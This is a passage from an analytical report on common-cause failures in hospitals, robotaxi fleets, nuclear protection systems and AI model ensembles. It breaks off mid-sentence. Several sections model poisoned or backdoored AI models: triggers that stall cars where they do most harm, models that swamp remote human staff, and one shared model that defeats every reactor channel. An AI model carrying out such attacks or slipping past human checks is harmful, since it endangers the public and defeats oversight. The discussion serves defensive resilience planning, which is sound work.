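2. For five months this did no harm. Every rule of this type, including those used in testing, accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never looked for it.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular 21st value. An automatic checker approved them because it also assumed that there would be 21.
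4. The program tried to read the missing value, reached into memory outside its list, and crashed Windows.

The error resembled a backdoor with an accidental trigger.

The mistake crashed whole computers because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows. In an ordinary program, it would have crashed only that program. CrowdStrike put part of Falcon in the kernel so that it could monitor every program start and file change, and block malicious software that loads before ordinary programs do. Microsoft's certification tests cover each new version of Falcon but not the rules CrowdStrike sends out afterwards.

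Falcon's AI models come with new versions of the program, so a poisoned model would have had to take this slower route. The certification process includes stability and performance tests, which might well catch a model that crashed the computer but probably wouldn't catch one with a backdoor.

### Repairing computers by hand

The faulty file was available for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Computers that were switched off or offline throughout that time were not affected. Withdrawing the file did not repair the affected computers. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so a computer could crash again before it had downloaded the correction.

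*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the repairs at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. ECU Health recorded 8,647 crashes across about 14,500 devices. Restarting fixed most of them, and the group told staff to try it twice. Another 729 devices needed a technician, who started the computer in a restricted mode, entered a recovery key if the disk was encrypted, and deleted the faulty file. If each of these repairs took 15 minutes, technicians would have spent about 180 hours on them.

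The first reports of crashes came at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike had corrected the file. The executive on call did not hear about them until 3:40, and the central command centre opened at 5:30. Dennis and colleagues consider this delay a missed opportunity. Some staff had read social media and feared a cyberattack. Shortly after noon, the group also had to warn staff about possible scammers posing as computer technicians.

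ECU Health recovered most devices within 24 hours, and Dennis and colleagues, who work there, report that it continued operations as usual. The timing helped, because few people were using the electronic health records at midnight, so many of the servers that deliver them were idle and did not crash. Many of the mobile phones recently given to nurses and doctors also kept working, and staff could use them to give medicines when the nearest computer was down.

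Other hospitals were affected more severely. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Massachusetts, could not open patients' records or its scheduling tools. It cancelled all non-urgent visits but kept emergency care open, according to TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments*. Its clinicians had to use paper. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* reports that a big part of the group's preparation since then has been updating its procedures for working without computers.

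### What internet scans can measure

*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, published in JAMA Network Open in 2025, is the broadest measurement of the outage. It used internet scanning, in which a computer repeatedly tries to contact services at public addresses and records which ones answer. The study matched addresses to 2,232 American hospitals and looked for services that stopped answering during the outage.

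Researchers found disruptions at 759 hospitals, or 34% of those they examined. The disruptions affected nearly 1,100 separate services. Of these, 239 had a direct role in patient care, and another 631 either had no clinical role or could not be classified. Most services recovered within six hours.

A scan can miss serious trouble in a hospital. At ECU Health, the records system kept running but staff could not open it from their crashed computers, so a scan of that system would have found nothing wrong. Scans can also overstate the trouble, because a ward may manage well on paper while a service is down, and some services fail on any ordinary day. They do not record whether a patient received a medicine late or a doctor misread a handwritten note. The figure of 759 therefore counts hospitals with visible computer failures, and the number where care suffered could be higher or lower.

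### Deaths during ransomware attacks

In a ransomware attack, criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment to release them. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) studies what happens to hospital patients during these attacks, using records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. An earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay covered 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

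Simply comparing death rates before and after an attack would be misleading, because a hospital under attack often turns ambulances away and so treats different patients. The researchers looked instead at people who were already in hospital when the attack began. They compared these patients with others who had arrived in the previous five weeks and whose stays had already ended. Patients with longer stays tend to be sicker, so the researchers subtracted the same difference at hospitals that were not under attack:

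effect = (D₁ − D₀) at attacked hospitals − (D₁ − D₀) at other hospitals

Here D₁ is the in-hospital death rate among patients present when the attack started, and D₀ is the rate among patients whose stays ended before then.

The estimated increase in the death rate was 1.27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.1. The average death rate was 3.7%, so this is a relative increase of about a third, or one extra death for every 79 patients. A comparison with hospitals that criminals attacked later gave an increase of 1.40 points. The estimate hardly changed when Neprash and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and treatment.

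The finding is less secure in other respects. Without the two largest attacks, the main estimate falls to 1.15 points and its confidence interval just includes zero. The draft, which used a broader comparison group, put the effect at 0.77 points. It also found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, so some patients who died during an attack might have died soon afterwards anyway.

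According to the draft, Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44% and emergency arrivals by ambulance fell by 26% in the first week of an attack. The number of patients returned to normal within two to three weeks.

Evidence from a shorter attack is mixed. WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017, infected hospitals in England's National Health Service, but a researcher found a way to stop it the same day. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day that week, with no difference in deaths. However, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals hit by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher for 2017.

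The attack is unlikely to have caused that difference. If 100 on the index represents the expected number of deaths, as is usual, 7 points means 7% more deaths over the whole year. For a single week of disruption to produce them all, deaths in that week would have had to rise by

7% × 52 = 364%

or to more than four times the normal number. The infected hospitals probably differed from the others in ways that also affected deaths, such as having less money to replace old computers.

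Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reviewed 59 studies but could not combine them into one estimate because the studies variously reported cancelled appointments, survival and staff accounts. They identified two groups of patients at particular risk. For people with a stroke, cardiac arrest or major injury, a delay of minutes or hours can determine the outcome. The second group, which includes cancer and diabetes patients, depends on digital equipment or records and can get worse quickly without them. A short outage probably endangers mainly the first group, while weeks of disruption also endanger people whose treatment can wait a day but not a month.

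### A rough estimate for a one-day outage

Suppose a hospital has 200 inpatients when its computers fail. At the rate in the ransomware study, about 2.5 more of them would die than usual. If the extra risk built up evenly over a week, a one-day outage would cause

200 × 0.0127 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.36 extra deaths

or about one for every three such hospitals. The true figure for July 2024 could be much lower. Many of the 759 hospitals lost no clinical service that the scans could identify, and a hospital can postpone routine work for a day without building up a long backlog. On the other hand, the first hours may be the most dangerous, since staff have not yet found the paper forms or worked out which systems are down.

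No single hospital could detect an effect this small, because about seven of its 200 patients would die in hospital even without an outage. Even with an unlimited comparison group, researchers would need around 90,000 patients, or 450 hospitals of this size, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The lack of a death toll from the outage is therefore weak evidence that nobody died.

Recovering from an attack usually takes far longer than recovering from an accident. Dennis and colleagues cite an average of 24 days of downtime after a successful attack on a hospital, whereas ECU Health closed its last command centre about 30 hours after the faulty update. CrowdStrike told its customers which file to delete, but after an attack a hospital also has to make sure that the intruders are gone before it can trust its computers. A hospital that found a poisoned model would have a similar problem, so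 ransomware attacks may be a better guide than the CrowdStrike outage to how long it would need its fallback.

### When neighbouring hospitals fail together

A supplier with many customers can turn a local fault into a national one. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance a year of losing its computers to a bad update. If they all use different suppliers, an average of one hospital a year loses its computers, and the chance that ten or more do so in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they all use the same supplier, the average is still one a year, but all 100 lose their computers together once a century on average.

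Death rates from ransomware attacks may understate the harm from a failure that affects a whole region, because hospitals are one another's fallback. In the ransomware study, nearby hospitals took in almost all the emergency patients that the attacked hospital turned away, and Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths there. That works when criminals attack one hospital in a region, but in July 2024 a third of the hospitals in the scanning study had disruptions on the same day.

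A hospital can also depend heavily on a supplier whose software it doesn't run. In 2024, criminals attacked the computers of Synnovis, which analyses blood tests for hospitals in London. The hospitals could not have prevented this by protecting their own computers. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm caused by cancelled transfusions and operations, and one confirmed death.

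Spreading work among more suppliers has drawbacks. A large company can afford more engineers, and CrowdStrike corrected its file in 78 minutes. If 100 small suppliers were each three times as likely to make a serious mistake as a large one, an average of three hospitals would fail each year instead of one. Each additional product also needs its own updates and gives attackers another possible way in. A hospital might get much of the benefit with fewer of these drawbacks by keeping a few devices on each ward that use a different security program and operating system from the rest.

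### The outages of November 2026

A shared supplier is only one reason several services might fail at about the same time. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit large American companies and government agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages air traffic, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence. The table combines accounts from *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026).

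| Date | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365, including email and Teams | A hidden defect in a network fix from the summer, combined with heavier traffic and reduced server capacity |
| 13 November | The FAA's network, which stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours | A flood of network traffic that destabilised old equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's payments | A software bug |
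| 17 November | Apple's App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 November | An NSA network for classified information | Scheduled maintenance, during which security patches stopped some systems from restarting |

The government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, and the companies also reported no evidence of either. Many people online had already blamed rogue AI agents. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested AI systems that write and change code could be contributing, but Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

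Coincidence is more plausible than it might seem. Downdetector, a website that collects reports of service problems, received nearly 6 million from the United States in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But Walker reports that the 30 days up to then had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. If major outages occur at random at a rate of five every 30 days, the expected number in a week is about 1.17, and

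chance of three or more in a week = 1 − e^(−1.17) × (1 + 1.17 + 1.17²/2) ≈ 11%

So even if all three happened in the same week, chance alone would produce about six weeks that bad each year. This cluster attracted more attention because it affected email, flights and bank accounts, which almost everyone uses.

Some of the outages may still have had a common cause. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, and organisations rushed to install patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to this patching. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the banking outages to botched patches, whereas JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a software bug. The explanation does not fit Microsoft, whose defective fix dated from the summer,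 before the PHP alert.

Where patching was to blame, the organisations were under the same pressure to change many systems quickly, and each could make its own mistake. This could happen without a shared faulty component like the one CrowdStrike's customers had, so using different suppliers would not protect them from it.

An attack is hard to rule out quickly. Grantham-Philips and colleagues also report that somebody broke into an unclassified CIA system, and that the breach became public only on 24 November. The breach has no known connection with the outages, but an attack could easily go unnoticed among so many accidents. Investigators can look for a component that all the failed systems share, and for a recent change that explains each failure. Emergency repairs may destroy some of this evidence. ECU Health, for example, wiped and reinstalled about 250 machines in July 2024. That was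 sensible for a known fault, but after an attack it could have erased the intruder's traces. A hospital should therefore copy a few affected machines before it repairs the rest.

### Installing patches quickly or waiting

When Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, ran technology for the city of Chicago and later for a hedge fund, he waited for other organisations to discover whether a patch broke anything before he installed it. He argues in an opinion article, *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026), that waiting is no longer safe, because attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within days. The NSA had told organisations to patch immediately or go offline.

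A simple formula shows how faster attacks change the best time to wait:

expected cost = a × A × d + p × C × (½)^d

Here d is the number of days an organisation waits, a is the daily chance that attackers exploit the flaw, and A is the loss if they do. p is the chance that the patch is faulty, and C is the cost of the outage it would cause. The last factor assumes that other users discover half of the remaining faults each day.

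Suppose an attack would cost $10 million, an outage would cost $1 million and 2% of patches are faulty. If the daily chance of attack is 0.01%, installing the patch immediately has an expected cost of $20,000, and waiting four days reduces this to $5,250. If the daily chance is 0.2%, waiting four days has an expected cost of more than $81,000, so installing the patch immediately is better.

AI is making several of these numbers worse. According to a Google report that Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe, attackers use language models to work out which flaws a patch fixes, so publishing a patch can make an attack more likely. AI has also increased the number of patches. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026, according to Goldstein. When staff have less time to test each patch, more faulty ones get through.

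Security specialists disagree about how long this will last. In Forlini's article, Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares the outages to closing a bridge for repairs, and hopes the number of patches will fall once companies have fixed the underlying flaws. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, blames the way organisations use the tools. An AI system may find a flaw in seconds, but the person who approves the patch cannot see which other systems it will affect. Steinhauer's hope depends on new software having fewer flaws than the old. AI is also speeding up coding, which leaves reviewers with more to check, so the number of patches may fall slowly.

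Waiting to install an update also protects a hospital only if others install it first. If every hospital waits four days, they all discover the fault on the fifth. A staged rollout avoids this, and CrowdStrike now uses one for its rules. The company also lets customers decide when and where to install them. Installing the July 2024 update more slowly would have done little harm, because it was not urgent. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the update as part of regular operations, meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques.

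A hospital can avoid putting every computer at risk at once by delaying an urgent patch on some of them for only a few hours. If half the computers on each ward receive it in the morning and the rest in the afternoon, a patch that crashes machines immediately will still leave every ward with some working computers.

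## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city, and driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Many stopped because too many cars sent requests for human help at once, although they could usually recognise a dark signal and nobody had attacked them. The stationary cars delayed an ambulance and fire crews, even though a city can manage without driverless taxis for an evening.

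### How the cars came to a stop

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first asks a remote employee to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these employees answer specific questions but do not drive the cars or watch them continuously, and that the car can reject their advice. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

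The timeline below combines Waymo's January filing to the state regulator (2026) with the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals fail, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:18 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to the substation, where they have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
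| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own sites have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 p.m. | Dispatchers send firefighters to another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of the units |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
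| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo took almost an hour to suspend the service after the requests surged. According to The Voice of San Francisco, company representatives told a city hearing in March 2026 that they had wanted passengers to finish their journeys, and that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately, because cars already out still had to park or return to a depot.

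Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. This total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It averages about two stops per car, though some reports misread it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's own crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

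Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the confirmation system worked at most junctions. The failures still mattered because they happened within a few hours of each other. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stops, citing trade secrets. Waymo later released the total, but not the length or location of each stop. Without those details, the city cannot distinguish a two-minute pause on a quiet street from an hour-long blockage outside a fire station.

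### Emergency crews on hold

San Francisco's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls totaled 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually texted Waymo's chief executive the locations of stalled cars, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

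The dispatchers had little time to spare because they received 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785. Most of the calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. The city also recorded seven reports of Waymo cars blocking public transport. One blockage delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes.

SFMTA acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout, which would have caused traffic jams anyway. The city did not state in its filing whether the late ambulance harmed a patient. But its count of incidents is probably too low, because staff were dealing with emergencies rather than recording every stalled car. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city found at least four cases.

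Six months before the blackout, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the December stoppage was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

### Why the queue grew

A remote support team that is more than large enough on a normal day can be overwhelmed within minutes. Suppose, for example, that a company has 1,000 cars on the road and each asks for help about once an hour, which makes about 17 requests a minute. Its 50 remote staff can each answer two requests a minute, or 100 in total, so they are idle most of the time. If the cars' problems are unrelated, requests will exceed 30 in only about one minute in a thousand. A manager who looked at these figures might reasonably decide that the company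 could manage with fewer staff.

Then a blackout puts out the traffic lights, and each car asks for help every five minutes:

requests = 1,000 ÷ 5 = 200 a minute

answers = 50 × 2 = 100 a minute

The queue grows by 100 cars a minute at first, then more slowly, because waiting cars send no new requests. After ten minutes, about 430 cars are waiting. The queue levels off at 500, when the 500 cars still moving send 100 requests a minute, which is as many as the staff can answer. Half the fleet is then stopped, and each car waits about five minutes for every answer.

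On real streets, the cars would also block each other. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars first. If staff answered requests in the order they arrived, they could attend to a car that still couldn't move because another was in its way.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. It has not published how many were working during the blackout or how quickly each could answer, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the queue was. The same staff also serve other cities, so if a cascading grid failure blacked out several cities at once, many more cars would need their help.

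### The capacity of a human fallback

A person who takes over from a machine can do only a limited amount of work in an hour. One person can support many machines that fail independently, but the company has to plan for a common-cause failure, in which all the machines need help at once. The company can learn little from records of ordinary days about how much help that would take.

Emergency call handling has the same problem. Suppose a call centre receives 120 calls an hour, close to San Francisco's average, and each takes three minutes. An AI system handles 80 of them, and three people answer the other 40. These people are busy two-thirds of the time, which leaves a comfortable margin. If the AI system stops, they can answer only 60 of the 120 calls an hour.

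The event that stops the system may also increase the number of calls. If calls rise by 40%, about as much as in San Francisco during the blackout, the queue grows by

168 − 60 = 108 callers an hour

After ten minutes, 18 people are waiting, and the next caller will wait about 18 minutes. The centre would need at least nine people to keep up. It might need more if staff had slowed from lack of practice, just as doctors who rely on AI may lose some skill.

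Instead of paying nine people to sit idle, the centre could train other city employees to answer calls, arrange for neighbouring centres to take some calls, or have a recorded message direct non-urgent callers elsewhere. Neighbouring centres could help only if they did not use the same AI system. The centre could also switch off its AI system during a drill, with extra staff standing by, and measure how quickly the queue grows.

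### What Waymo and the regulators changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about failed traffic signals. It can now also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Waymo's product director says that cars at dark junctions "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Reducing requests works for a fleet of any size, whereas a company that relies on staff to answer them has to hire more as its fleet grows. But this remedy only reduces requests caused by failed signals, and other events could also make many cars ask for help at once. Waymo also told the March hearing it had improved staffing for major incidents, but did not say by how much.

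California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new rules in April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds, a requirement that comes from a 2024 state law and so was not a response to the blackout. Local officials can electronically declare an emergency zone, which driverless cars must leave within two minutes, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. The department can also limit a fleet's size or where it operates.

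A company could answer the phone in 30 seconds and still leave its cars waiting for remote staff. In the invented example, a car that needed confirmation before leaving an emergency zone would wait about five minutes and miss the two-minute deadline. SFMTA has asked the state to go further by requiring emergency plans that grow with the fleet, along with joint exercises to test them.

On 4 July 2026, three days after the emergency rules took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of charge and needed towing. The shared cause this time was congestion, so marking a blackout would not have helped. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor then asked the state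 for standards covering major events and emergencies.

Waymo acted earlier when storms approached in November 2026. It reduced its fleet before heavy rain on 18 November and suspended the service at about 11 a.m., though one car still blocked a flooded junction, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Barmann (2026) reports in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco five days later, before the next storms arrived. In the invented example, halving the fleet before the lights failed would have kept requests to the 100 a minute that staff could answer, but nobody can forecast a substation fire the way they can forecast a storm.

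### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

A larger share of a city's robotaxis may have stopped in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 cars from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped, according to a traffic police officer in a video cited by The Express Tribune (2026). Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some of the stopped cars were on an expressway, and there were minor collisions. Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure".

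According to a July commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026), the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which reportedly triggered a safety rule that made them stop where they were. The commentary also reports that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours and that the emergency buttons did not bring effective help. Another passenger reached customer service within seconds, was told that a network fault was to blame, and left the car, according to FintecDaily (2026). FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not published the cause or its repairs, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.

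If that explanation is correct, extra remote staff would not have solved the problem, because the cars could not reach them. In San Francisco, the connection worked but too few people were available to answer. A draft Chinese standard, described in the ifeng commentary, would require cars to handle such situations with their own equipment when remote help fails. Pulling over is harder than stopping in the lane because the car has to find a safe gap without help, but pulling over would leave the road clear.

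Chinese authorities lifted their suspension of robotaxi authorisations in July after several months, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mainly the outer districts.

### What a deliberate attack would add

An attacker who waited for an earthquake could cause far more disruption, because stalled cars might then block evacuation routes or delay fire engines. SFMTA raises this danger in its filing. A backdoor triggered by a date or location could stop many cars where they would do the most harm. A poisoned model might also make cars drive into people.

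An attacker could paralyse a fleet without making any car drive dangerously. If a poisoned model lowered the cars' confidence at ordinary junctions, they would send the remote staff more requests than they could handle, and each request would look reasonable. Waymo's new alert detects requests about failed traffic signals, so it might miss a rise in other kinds. The company could stop the cars from sending requests, as it now can in a blackout, but that would remove human checks from a poisoned model. A false blackout marker would have a similar effect, so a company should confirm each one with the electricity supplier.

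American lawmakers have also raised national security concerns about remote staff, some of whom work in the Philippines. Waymo allows only a specialist team in the United States to move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). As a further safeguard, the car can reject bad advice, but this would offer little protection if the attacker had poisoned the model that makes that decision.

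Waymo resumed most of its service the day after the blackout, but after an attack it might have to keep every car parked until engineers had checked the software. If all 829 cars in the affected area needed towing, 20 crews each moving one car an hour would take more than 41 hours to clear the streets.

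## Nuclear reactor protection: backups that do not share a fault

Waymo's remote staff were an adequate backup for any one car in San Francisco, but not for hundreds of cars at once. Nuclear engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A reactor's shutdown system contains several copies of its main parts, and regulators expect designers to consider what happens if one fault disables every copy. These systems normally follow fixed rules rather than machine-learning models, so they are an example of engineering practice, not AI failure. The practice is difficult to copy with AI because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

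### How the channels vote

A reactor may have to shut down within seconds, for example if a coolant pump stops. Several separate sets of sensors and electronics, called channels, compare measurements such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits. A channel signals for a shutdown if a measurement crosses its limit. In pressurised water reactors, the most common type, the system then cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods. The rods fall into the core and stop the chain reaction. A power failure also releases the rods, so the system fails safe.

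Suppose a reactor has three channels and shuts down only when at least two signal a shutdown. If each channel gives one false signal a year that lasts an hour, a system that acted on any single signal would shut the reactor down needlessly about three times a year. Requiring two signals reduces that to about once in 1,500 years, because two false signals would rarely overlap.

The vote also allows for a channel that fails to respond. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands (p = 0.001) and the failures are independent, the system misses a shutdown only when at least two fail together:

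3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 in a million

### When one fault disables every channel

Physical parts often fail almost independently because they wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the same cannot be assumed of software. Identical copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so they fail on the same input.

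Engineers allow for this by estimating what share of a channel's failures would strike all the channels at once. If the share is 5%, these failures alone defeat the system

0.05 × 0.001 = 50 times in a million

Independent failures add about 3 more. A fourth identical channel would reduce the total only from 53 to 50, because it would have the same fault as the other three.

Suppose that all three channels use the same poisoned AI model to decide when to shut down. They read nearly the same conditions, so they fail to shut the reactor down in the same cases, and the chance of failure returns to 1 in 1,000. If an attacker triggers a backdoor in the model, all three channels will fail.

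The last column below adds a backup of a different design, which fails once in 100 demands and shares no fault with the channels.

| Situation | Missed shutdowns per million demands, three channels | With the different backup |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 3 | 0.03 |
| 5% of failures shared | 53 | 0.5 |
| Same AI model, ordinary errors | 1,000 | 10 |
| Same AI model, attacker presents the trigger | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

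Even this mediocre backup makes the system 100 times safer against accidents. During an attack, however, it is the only protection left, and it fails to shut down the reactor one time in 100, which may be far too often. Designing for attacks would therefore require a much better backup than designing for accidents alone.

### Why regulators ask for diversity

In February 1983, the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically. Its two main circuit breakers were supposed to back each other up, but poor maintenance had left the same small part sticking in both. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 25 seconds later, using a different mechanism on the same breakers. The automatic system had also failed three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment.

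The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in 1984 by requiring separate equipment to limit the damage if a reactor failed to shut down. When computers began to replace older electronics, the NRC extended the idea to software. Since 1993, its policy has been that designers should assume a shared software fault could disable the protection system. They have to show that the plant would remain safe, or provide another way to perform the same function. In 2023, the NRC began to accept other solutions if estimates of risk justified them.

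British regulators took a similar position on the reactor design for Hinkley Point C. The developers added a backup protection system that contains no computers. It is less flexible than software, but a software fault cannot disable it.

### Whether separately written programs fail separately

A cheaper way to get diversity would be to have several teams write the same program and take a majority vote of the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each passed 200 random tests and was then run on a million more.

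Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so a shared teacher cannot explain them. People working alone get the hard parts of a problem wrong in similar ways.

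The experiment covered one small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting is less reliable than the usual arithmetic implies, not that it is useless. Critics disputed their work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misrepresenting it.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, 48 of which passed the first 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

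Voting still helped. A single program failed an average of 387 tests, and a group of three failed 131. If the failures had been independent, the average for a group of three would have been less than one. But groups varied widely. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 (about two-thirds) never failed. The other 5,452 must therefore have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program. An engineer who chose three programs at random would have had about a one-third chance of gaining almost nothing from voting.

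Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had used the same specification and thought it was not the cause. If it is the cause, writing it more clearly might help as much as adding another program.

The agents' results do not depend on one unusual task. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 224 programming problems. Combining five solutions by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the solutions came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or instructions.

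Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that two software versions fail independently at the reliability the most critical systems need, because no practical test is long enough. Designers therefore have to look for causes that could affect both versions, such as a shared specification or supplier.

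### How often AI models make the same mistake

A hospital or grid operator might instead ask several AI models the same question and take the majority answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

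Models from the same company were more alike, but so were more accurate models, even from different companies. An operator who buys the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less diversity than one who buys a mixture of good and mediocre models. Some of the agreement could come from mistakes in the official answers, because two models that both gave the right answer would then count as making the same error, but this is unlikely to explain such a large effect.

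Shared mistakes can make a vote worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

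Numerical forecasts show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, it cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging them multiplies the typical error by

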